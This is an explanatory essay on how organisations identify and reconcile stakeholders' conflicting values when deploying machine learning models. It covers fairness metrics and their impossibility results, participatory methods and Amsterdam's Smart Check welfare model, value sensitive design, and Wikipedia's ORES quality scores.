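# Negotiating stakeholder preferences in machine learning deployment: methods for finding and reconciling conflicting values

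## What people disagree about when a model is deployed

Organisations use machine learning models, programs that learn patterns from past cases, to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical treatment or bail. Before an organisation deploys a model (uses it on real cases), somebody has to decide what it should predict, which mistakes matter most and how evenly those mistakes should be distributed among people. People with a stake in these choices often disagree. Researchers in several fields have developed methods for finding out what those people want, measuring how they rank the options, and using the results to reach a decision.

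A stakeholder is anyone who builds, runs, uses or is affected by a model. A decision subject is someone about whom the model makes or informs a decision. A value is something a person considers important in general, such as equal treatment or privacy. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as one candidate model over another. People who share a value can still have conflicting preferences. For example, of two people who value equal treatment, one may want the same cut-off for every applicant and the other may want the same approval rate for every group.

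For example, a lender might want a model to score loan applications. The model estimates each applicant's chance of repayment from their income, debts and payment history, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. The lender wants profit and few defaults. Applicants want credit, and those who would repay don't want the lender to mistake them for likely defaulters. A regulator wants the lender to obey discrimination law and be able to show that it does. The developers need a goal precise enough to code and test.

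### Facts, interests and values

Some disagreements among these four are about facts, such as whether men and women repay at different rates or whether the model would get worse without postcodes. More data will usually settle these, but not always. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) show this limit with two cases in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In one, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between two groups, and the score is wealth. In the other, the score combines an applicant's financial activity with a feature that reveals little except group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. Many people would call the first score reasonable and the second profiling. Yet scores, outcomes and group membership follow exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no test that uses only those three can tell the cases apart. Doing so also requires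 knowledge of what causes what.

Interests are what each party stands to gain or lose. Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so one loan to a defaulter costs it as much as turning away about four and a half good borrowers. Good borrowers weigh these errors differently, because they are the ones refused loans they would have repaid. Such conflicts leave room for trade, since a lender may give up some profit to lower its risk of litigation or bad press.

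People can agree completely on the numbers and still disagree about values. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) confirmed both patterns in the same data, which was possible because the two sides were measuring different kinds of equality.

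Disagreements about a model also mix questions of fact with questions of value. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, contrast two readings of a gap between groups: it may reflect legitimate differences in effort, talent or choice, or it may result from systemic injustice that a fair system ought to correct. Evidence can help show which reading fits a given repayment gap, but even a full explanation of the gap would not settle the moral question of what a lender owes to people whose poor credit history is not their own doing.

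### The choices that carry values

The lender has to decide what to predict before anyone can write code. In the American credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, "default" meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, 18% of people default by this definition, but the chance of default on an individual new loan is only about 2%. A lender that predicts default on any account will penalise people who would have repaid its own loan. The outcome may also reflect past injustice. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which a prejudiced employer turns someone down and the resulting unemployment leads to a missed loan payment.

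People also disagree about which features a model should use. Leaving out race and gender may not make a model fair, because other features can carry the same information. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If one ethnic group also prefers red cars but doesn't drive any worse, its members pay more without posing any extra risk. In the simple linear version of this example, adding race to the model removes the unfairness, because the model can then separate the group's preference for red cars from aggressive driving.

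Someone must also choose whom to protect. Discrimination law names features such as age, gender and race, and people sometimes add others, such as foreign-worker status. According to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), AI experts often check only one protected feature. A model can treat women and men equally, and young and old equally, while treating young women badly. Equality across such combinations is called subgroup fairness. Splitting people into more groups leaves fewer cases in each, which makes unfairness harder to measure.

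People also disagree about which fairness metric to use, meaning the formula that scores how equally a model treats groups or individuals. Luo and colleagues cite a count of 109 proposed metrics, with more than 20 in wide use. People can also disagree about the fairness threshold, the largest departure from perfect equality that still counts as fair. One convention treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below 80% of the most favoured group's rate; *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces this convention to American employment law. Another allows a gap of up to ten percentage points. The two can give different results. For example, approval rates of 10% and 5% pass the ten-point test because they differ by only five points, but they fail the 80% test because the lower rate is only half the higher one.

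How much accuracy or money to give up for fairness is also a choice. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit their hypothetical lender would keep under different rules, compared with setting a separate cut-off for each racial group and no fairness rule. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of that profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid had a much harder time qualifying. Requiring equal approval rates across racial groups among people who would repay kept 92.8%. Also requiring equal rates among people who would default reduced this to 80.2%, while requiring equal approval rates among all applicants kept 69.8%. These figures come from one dataset and one assumed break-even point, and a more accurate score would reduce the profit lost by requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay.

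Some people prefer the single cut-off for reasons other than profit. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved for bail decisions that if a court wants equal detention rates, or equal rates of wrongful detention, across racial groups while protecting public safety as well as it can, it generally has to use different cut-offs for different groups. A single cut-off protects public safety better and holds every individual to the same standard, which is what many people mean by fairness.

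Finally, people may disagree about whether to deploy a model at all. This question is easy to forget, and people who start a meeting by choosing a metric have already assumed there will be a model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a court might do better to replace detention with supervision than to refine its risk score. The lender also has alternatives, such as keeping its loan officers or letting the model approve applications but never refuse them.

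### Eight fairness metrics

The table covers the eight metrics that Luo, Nakao and colleagues explained to people without AI training in a credit-rating study (*EARN Fairness*, 2025). Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Y = 0 means the applicant would default. Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan. P is a share or probability.

| Metric | What it requires of the lender | Quantity to equalise |
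|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal shares of each group get loans | P(Ŷ = 1) in each group |
| Equal opportunity | Among people who would repay, equal shares get loans | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1), the true positive rate |
| Predictive equality | Among people who would default, equal shares get loans | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0), the false positive rate |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity and predictive equality together | Both of those rates |
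| Outcome test | Among people who get loans, equal shares repay | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1), the positive predictive value |
| Conditional statistical parity | Among applicants alike on "legitimate" features, such as credit history, equal shares of each group get loans | P(Ŷ = 1 given those features) in each group |
| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant would get the same decision had they belonged to another group | P(Ŷ = 1) for the same person, in the actual and the imagined case |
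| Consistency | Applicants with similar files get similar decisions | Each Ŷ and the average Ŷ of the nearest similar applicants |

The first six metrics measure group fairness, or subgroup fairness when applied to combinations of features. Counterfactual fairness and consistency measure individual fairness. Several of these metrics have caveats.

Demographic parity ignores who would repay a loan. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when the recorded outcome is untrustworthy, and warns that it misleads when the groups' outcomes truly differ. A careless lender can satisfy it by choosing good borrowers from one group and random applicants from the other.

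The outcome test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, has a subtler flaw. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. If most approved applicants in one group have about a 95% chance, and most in the other about 75%, the groups' repayment rates will differ even though everyone faced the same standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) reports that this effect produced misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

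People use two versions of counterfactual fairness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates the looser one with a loan application, where the decision must stay the same if the applicant's race or gender changes and every other attribute does not. Any model that ignores race and gender passes that test automatically. Kusner and colleagues meant a stricter version, in which changing the applicant's group also changes whatever group membership causes, perhaps schooling or income. To apply it, stakeholders must agree on a causal model of how applicants came to have the attributes in their files, which is a lot to agree on. Even a perfect forecast of default fails this version if group membership is among the causes of default.

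Treating people consistently requires an agreed measure of how similar they are. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) introduced the idea that similar people deserve similar treatment, but it takes the measure of similarity as given. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) took a step towards learning one from data. Somebody still has to decide whether two applicants with equal incomes but unequal family wealth count as similar.

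*Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) sets out the older moral positions behind the metrics. Someone who cares most about not leaving people worse off will favour predictive equality when the decision is a punishment, because the worry is false positives, and equal opportunity when it is a benefit such as a loan, because the worry is that deserving people miss out. Someone who thinks rewards should follow effort will lean towards conditional statistical parity and then have to argue over which features reflect effort. Leben doubts that "better off" and "worse off" separate so cleanly, and lending supports his doubt, since a loan that ends in default can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. People disagree over these metrics in practice, with data scientists in one lending study favouring group fairness and domain experts favouring individual fairness.

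### Why the metrics conflict

If the metrics were compatible, stakeholders could adopt all of them and go home. One equation shows why they can't:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that would repay. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of these good borrowers who get loans. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters who get loans. Chouldechova writes the last factor, TPR, as the equivalent 1 − FNR, where FNR is the share of good borrowers the lender refuses.

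The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. For every approved applicant who repays, (1 − PPV)/PPV approved applicants default. The approved applicants who repay make up p × TPR of the group, so multiplying the two gives the approved defaulters as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group that would default, gives the FPR. The equation holds however the model works, and whether a model or a loan officer makes the decision.

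Now suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 would repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 would repay. The model's TPR and PPV are both 0.8 for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved and would default | 100 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
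| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The lender passes equal opportunity and the outcome test. It fails demographic parity, predictive equality and equalized odds, and its approval ratio of 0.4 is half the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires. The counts alone are not enough to check the other three metrics, which require the applicants' files, a measure of similarity or a causal model.

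Each fix makes another outcome worse. If the lender approves 50% of group B to match group A, it makes 500 loans in a group with only 200 good borrowers. At least 300 of those loans default, so PPV for group B is at most 40%. Even meeting the 80% rule would mean 400 loans to group B and at least 200 defaults.

Suppose instead that the lender wants equalized odds and raises group B's false positive rate to 20%. It then approves 160 good borrowers and 160 defaulters in group B, so half of its loans to that group fail, compared with a fifth in group A. Alternatively, it could approve fewer applicants in group A until the false positive rate there falls to 5%, keeping PPV at 80%. By the equation, group A's TPR then drops to 0.2, and 300 good borrowers who previously got loans no longer do.

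The last two repairs are instances of a general result. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a score with equal PPV across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. In her COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar conclusion about scores that are probabilities. They wanted a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance in each group, people who would repay to have the same average score in each group, and people who would default to have the same average score in each group. No score meets all three conditions except in two special cases.

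Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of the group who would repay. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups but p is not, the approval rates match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the lender approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate and does no better than chance at telling them apart. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) collects such results. It shows that when base rates differ, no score that is both useful and imperfect can satisfy any two of the three traditional families of criteria: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates, and equal meaning of a given score. It also proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further criterion will detect the difference. Stakeholders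 therefore still have to choose among criteria, even if they add more metrics.

### Exceptions and near misses

The special cases are equal base rates and perfect prediction. If 500 people in each group would repay, equal TPR and PPV give equal false positive rates (FPR), as the equation shows. If the lender could foresee every default, PPV would be 1 and FPR would be 0 in both groups, but the lender would still not achieve demographic parity, since it would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

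Base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule based on how burdensome compliance is and how they expect to be classified. A designer can then adjust the rewards until the groups' base rates match. But if compliance is systematically more burdensome for one group, that group must be offered larger rewards. A lender, for example, might have to give group B better terms, which many applicants in group A would call unfair and the law may forbid.

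Most organisations don't need exact equality, and approximate equality is possible in more cases than the theorems suggest. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the false positive rate, the false negative rate and PPV each differ by up to five percentage points between groups. Solutions existed for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20. In 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute from five real datasets, they found some number of approvals at which a fair selection existed. However, they searched using the true outcomes, so their results don't show that anyone can train a model to find these selections.

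The gap in the lending example is 30 points, more than Bell and colleagues found comfortable. A much better model, with PPV at 95% and TPR still at 80% in both groups, would lower the false positive rates to about 4% and 1%, within a five-point tolerance. A lender could also meet that tolerance by keeping PPV at 80% but lending to only a fifth of the people in each group who would repay. The rates would then be 5% and 1.25%, but 560 of the 700 people who would have repaid would go without a loan. In both cases, the rate in group A is still four times the rate in group B. A tolerance in percentage points is easy to meet when the rates themselves are small, so stakeholders who agree on "five points" should also look at how the lender met it.

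### Where the methods come from

Most methods for dealing with these conflicts come from outside machine learning. Participatory design developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions worked to give employees a say in the computer systems their employers were introducing. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, offers ways to identify the people a technology affects and build what they care about into its technical details. Social choice theory studies rules for combining many people's rankings into one decision. Its modern form dates from Kenneth Arrow's work around 1950, and it has its own impossibility theorem. Negotiation theory combines the mathematics of bargaining, which John Nash began around the same time, with practical advice on finding the interests behind people's stated positions.

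## Deciding who takes part and what is open to change

Before anyone can discuss these conflicts, an organiser has to decide who takes part and which choices their input can change. The two decisions depend on each other. If a lender has already signed a contract for a model, refused applicants can still help choose a fairness metric, but those who object to automated lending have little reason to take part.

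### Which choices are open

The city of Amsterdam tells its staff to explain at the outset how much residents can influence, what part they will play and how the city will use their contributions (*Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, openresearch.amsterdam). A lender could do the same with a one-page list of decisions. The law settles some, such as whether race can be a feature, and the lender may reserve others, such as the smallest profit it will accept. The list should mark each remaining decision as open or closed: what the model predicts, which groups to protect, which metric and threshold to use, and whether to deploy at all.

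The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wants organisers to keep that last choice open. It developed its guidance with a partner, SocietyInside, using input from more than 300 people and groups. Under ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), engagement is meaningful only if it produces concrete outcomes, which can include dropping a product whose risks nobody can reduce. ECNL therefore advises organisers to start while the product is still an idea. ECNL's *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* (2025) acknowledges a drawback of starting this early, which came up in a trial with the social media platform Discord. People who join before the design phase can influence a product's direction, but they have less concrete information to work with.

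### Who should settle what is fair

One view is that experts should reason from principles. Leben treats a model's successes and errors as benefits and burdens to distribute, so the choice of metric can follow from a stated theory of fair distribution. He imagines a model that labels half of 600 white prisoners and half of 200 black prisoners high-risk, and 90% of those labels are correct in each group. But among prisoners who would not reoffend, it mislabels 10 of 60 black prisoners and only 30 of 310 white ones. People who hold designers responsible only for what they intend, here the labels themselves, can accept this model, while those who ask whom it harms will reject it. Experts can show what follows from each principle, but somebody still has to choose the principle.

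Legislators have a good claim to make that choice, because voters can remove them and a law also binds organisations that would never consult anyone. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's elected council, took this view of a welfare-fraud model in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), saying that questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified belong to politics or ethics and can't be settled with a checkbox. But laws are general, so discrimination law may name the protected features and still leave a lender to choose among dozens of metrics.

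The third view gives priority to the people a model affects. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) argues for starting with those most likely to be harmed, because they can point to specific changes that will also protect everyone else. She doesn't claim that they represent the whole public, which matters when interests differ. Welfare applicants, for example, know how a needless investigation harms them, but taxpayers also have an interest in how the city spends its money.

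These claims apply to different choices, so an organiser doesn't have to pick one group for every choice. Legislators can set limits that no workshop may cross, such as a ban on certain features. Experts can say which combinations of metrics are possible. The lender needs applicants to say whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a longer wait for a decision, because neither legislators nor experts are well placed to judge that.

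### Mapping the people a model affects

Organisers tend to invite the people they already deal with. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that used participatory methods and sorted the people recruited into six roles: data creators, decision users, clients, collaborators, decision subjects and regulators. Most projects recruited people who would use the system or who produced and labelled its data. If the lender did the same, it would recruit loan officers and data labellers but no applicants. Some projects left people out deliberately. The developers of one tool for healthcare workers did not involve patients, who were harder to engage and only indirectly connected to the tool.

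A better stakeholder map starts with a single decision and follows its consequences. When the lender refuses a loan, the applicant's partner and children may lose the home they hoped to buy. If a borrower defaults, a guarantor may have to repay the loan. Past borrowers supplied the records used to train the model, and some people never apply because they expect a refusal. None of these people use the system, and those who never apply don't appear in its data.

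ECNL advises organisers to look for variety in demographics, location, expertise and lived experience, and to prioritise the people most directly affected. The stakeholder map also determines what developers measure. Amsterdam's bias analysis of its welfare model did not check whether applicants had children, and reporters later found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents.

### Choosing participants

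Once the organiser knows which groups matter, there are four common ways to find people from them.

| Route | Main costs | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Low, especially online | People with little time, or little interest in technology |
| Random selection | Invitations, briefing, facilitation and payment | Small groups, unless the organiser deliberately invites more of them |
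| Representatives on a standing panel | Long commitment from a few people, plus staff support | People whose circumstances differ from the members' |
| Advocacy groups | Payment for staff time, and months or years building trust | People outside any organisation, and concerns that aren't on its agenda |

Amsterdam keeps a panel of residents who have signed up for surveys. They respond at a high rate because they are already interested, but this also makes them less representative of the city. To reach other people, the city worked with Digital Rights House, whose staff held informal interviews in parks and community centres. The interviews reached residents who would not have thought of taking part, but the method is hard to scale.

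Random selection protects against self-selection, and organisers can match the sample to the population on age, sex or education. Young objects that random selection may dilute the concerns of the people with most at stake. In Amsterdam, for example, around 35,000 of roughly 930,000 residents were on welfare at the end of 2024, so a random panel of 100 would include about four recipients, and a random panel of 15 would more often than not include none. Inviting extra recipients would give them enough seats, but the panel would then no longer mirror the city.

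The projects that Kim and colleagues reviewed most often reached participants through organisations. The five researchers they interviewed all relied heavily on personal networks. Cold calls brought in new partners but often failed. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a collaborator. Another interviewee left out a group because the legal and logistical work of including it could have added years to the project, but later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than nothing.

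Combining several ways of involving people often works better than relying on one. Amsterdam's computer vision team surveyed the residents' panel in August 2023 about images from camera cars, then used the findings to help set up a smaller citizen panel that now follows the work in depth.

### From consultation to a binding say

Taking part in a decision doesn't give participants power over the result. Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the usual reference, distinguishes token consultation from delegated power. Archon Fung separates the questions of who participates, how they deliberate and what authority they have, so even a perfectly representative assembly can have no authority.

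In the lending example, the lender might only tell applicants about the model. In a consultation, the lender asks for their views and then decides alone. In a partnership, applicants' representatives sit on the committee that chooses the model. If applicants have a binding say, they might be able to veto deployment or make the final choice from a list of models the lender has said it can afford. Organisers can also give the votes of people with more at stake more weight, though this creates other problems.

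Surveys of practice give mixed evidence about how much power participants get. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects and found that participation was mostly community-led, co-design or governance-oriented. Participants most often had input on defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often on developing or training the model. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions, so the catalogue cannot show how common such influence is. The search was also mainly in English and German. In the smaller collection that Kim and colleagues assembled, most participation came during dataset development or after deployment, when the main design choices may already be fixed. Delgado and colleagues, whose review Mushkani cites, found that projects differ substantially in how much agency they give participants.

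Power over a design may also matter little if nobody uses the result. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said that non-profit partners had stopped using their tools after the handover.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would screen new welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation, a job caseworkers had been doing. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share justified, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Officials also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud, and it resigned in 2021 after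 nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 features, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

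Amsterdam chose the false positive share as its fairness metric, which is the number of people in a group who are wrongly flagged divided by the group's size. Officials reasoned that each group should bear an equal burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model under four metrics.

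| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants (demographic parity) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (predictive equality) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

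Non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse on the city's metric. Among people who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The gap is smaller on the city's metric because it divides by all applicants, and a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation. Dutch applicants did worse on the last metric.

The Participation Council was a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, about two years into the work. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model was meant to detect errors as well as fraud, so the share of applications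 it was meant to catch was higher than 3%, but the objection to scoring every applicant still applies.

At the council's urging, the city reduced the number of features and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. It didn't stop the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because members feared another scandal.

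In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
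| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Model after correction | Almost equal for Western and non-Western nationalities | Men, as before |
| Live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

In the first test, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This nearly closed the gap on the city's metric, but the gap in false discovery rates and the bias against full-time parents both grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the correction could also hide unfairness to subgroups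 such as migrant women.

The city then publicly said, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It wrote the entry before it had the pilot results. Elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had set for the pilot to start. IJmker felt that the city was informing the councillors rather than asking them to decide.

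The pilot ran for about three months in mid-2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias had reversed direction.

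De Koning's team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the Smart Check pilot, and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications, a process in which the city had measured biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates had also wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients, so ending Smart Check met only some of their demands.

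The city abolished the council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the council system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A year later the city set up a successor. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the members and must consider their advice if it arrives on time, but doesn't have to follow it. Members of the old council cannot join, which the city says is to give other people a turn.

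### Does participation only lend legitimacy?

Critics call the worst form of participation "participation washing". Kim and colleagues summarise Sloane and colleagues (2022) as charging that participation can benefit designers at participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. They also cite Birhane and colleagues (2022) among those who judge projects by whether they empower participants and make the governance of AI more democratic, a standard that even a well-attended workshop can fail to meet.

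Smart Check supports part of the charge. The council could change which features went into the model but could not stop the project, although that was its main request. In its guidelines, the city later presented the project as an example of citizen participation and praised the council's "valuable input" without mentioning that the council had advised the city to stop. Someone who read only the guidelines would reasonably assume that the council had supported the project.

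The council did not consent, though. It stopped cooperating and put its reasons in writing, while privacy officials and consultants gave their approval. If the city had not asked benefit recipients, every group it consulted about the model would have approved it. Although the council had no power over the decision, consulting it produced a public objection, and its fear of discrimination later proved justified in the pilot.

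It is less clear that the city was wrong to continue. Stopping in March 2022 would have saved money and avoided testing the model on real applicants, but it would also have left the old process in place with its biases unmeasured. Still, the city could have checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias without building a model to replace them, and that might have been a better response to the council's complaint.

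Participants have had more influence elsewhere. ECNL also tested its framework in Amsterdam, on "scan bikes" that use image recognition in public spaces. According to ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*, residents' input led to concrete changes in the system and more trust that the city would act on feedback. However, ECNL was judging its own framework and doesn't say what the changes were. Kim and colleagues describe a stronger example, in which workers contributed data to their own campaign about pay set by an algorithm. The workers were investigating a system that others had imposed on them, so their participation didn't endorse it.

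A fairer procedure does not necessarily make people accept a system. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions, and most of their opposition remained. Consultation may also fail to produce the acceptance its organisers hope for.

To make the effect of participation visible, ECNL recommends that organisers tell participants which suggestions they adopted, which they rejected and why, and that they keep collecting feedback after launch. For Smart Check, that would have meant publishing the council's advice to stop next to the city's reasons for going ahead. The lender can prepare for the same situation by stating, before it invites anyone, who has the authority to cancel the model and what evidence would persuade them to do so.

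## Finding out which values are at stake

Once the lender has decided who takes part, its staff need to find out what those people value before asking them to pick a fairness metric. People can't sensibly choose between equal opportunity and demographic parity until they know what they want the metric to protect. Researchers often skip this step. According to Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, they rarely develop metrics with the people a system affects most, and more often adopt standard definitions and assume that these fit every setting. Several frameworks help organisers find out what people value.

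### Value sensitive design

In value sensitive design, designers carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and repeat them as they learn more. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, explains what each involves.

The conceptual investigation is mostly reading and thinking. Designers list the direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output, and the indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. They write down how each group could benefit or suffer, name the value behind each benefit or harm, and define it. Definitions matter because people use the same word for different things. Friedman and colleagues define trust as a relationship in which people believe that others who could harm them won't. Some computer scientists use the word to mean confidence that a machine will perform as expected. A lender's staff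 could trust an accurate model in the computer scientists' sense while applicants still doubted that the lender meant well.

In the empirical investigation, designers use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how people understand these values, which they put first, and whether they act as they say they would. In the technical investigation, designers examine the technology itself. For example, a clear picture on an office video link shows colleagues who is at their desk, while a blurred picture gives everyone more privacy.

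An early project on web cookies combined all three. The researchers first defined informed consent as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and a clear chance to agree or refuse. They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against this definition and found that in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default. They redesigned the Mozilla browser to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. While testing the new design, they added minimal distraction to their definition, because people who face constant requests for consent may stop reading them.

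When two values conflict, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to look for a design that serves both before choosing between them. If no such design exists, they recommend discussion among stakeholders, but they don't explain how to run it or what to do if it fails.

### Value dams and flows

Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and colleagues introduced a more definite method, value dams and flows, in 2007 while working on a software company's internal groupware. A value dam is a feature or policy that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose. A value flow is one that many stakeholders want. Designers avoid the dams first, because strong opposition from even a small group can make a system fail, and then add as many flows as they can.

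Suppose the lender surveys 200 people. It treats a feature as a dam if at least 5% strongly oppose it, and as a flow if at least 60% want it.

| Proposed feature | Want it | Strongly oppose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for every refusal | 84% | 1% | Flow |
| Scoring applicants' bank transactions | 66% | 9% | Dam, although most people want it |
| Showing applicants their score as a colour | 30% | 2% | Neither |

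The 18 people who strongly oppose using bank transactions outweigh the 132 who want them used. The designers might then let applicants choose whether to share their transactions, and survey people again.

The method protects minorities better than a majority vote, but somebody has to choose the percentages. Anyone who knows the rule can also exaggerate their opposition to block a feature. The method fails when each alternative has enough strong opponents to block it. If 7% strongly oppose separate cut-offs for different groups and 8% strongly oppose a single cut-off, both options are dams, and the lender has no acceptable way to use a cut-off.

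### Values behind Wikipedia's quality scores

Haiyi Zhu and colleagues adapted value sensitive design to algorithms. In their method, value-sensitive algorithm design, developers learn stakeholders' values early, base design choices on them, and judge the result by its acceptability and wider effects as well as its accuracy. In *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) applied this method to ORES, a service that scores Wikipedia edits and articles for quality. Volunteers use tools built on these scores to find damaging edits. Such tools warranted study because many newcomers had left Wikipedia after other editors used automated tools to undo their first contributions.

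The researchers interviewed 16 people, including ORES's creator Aaron Halfaker, Wikimedia Foundation staff, outside researchers, volunteer developers and seven editors. They grouped the remarks into themes and found five shared values: reducing maintenance work, leaving final decisions to humans, supporting different ways of working, engaging positively with diverse editors, and establishing trust in both people and algorithms. They then posted a draft on a public Wikipedia forum, where editors agreed with the list and stressed that human authority was critical.

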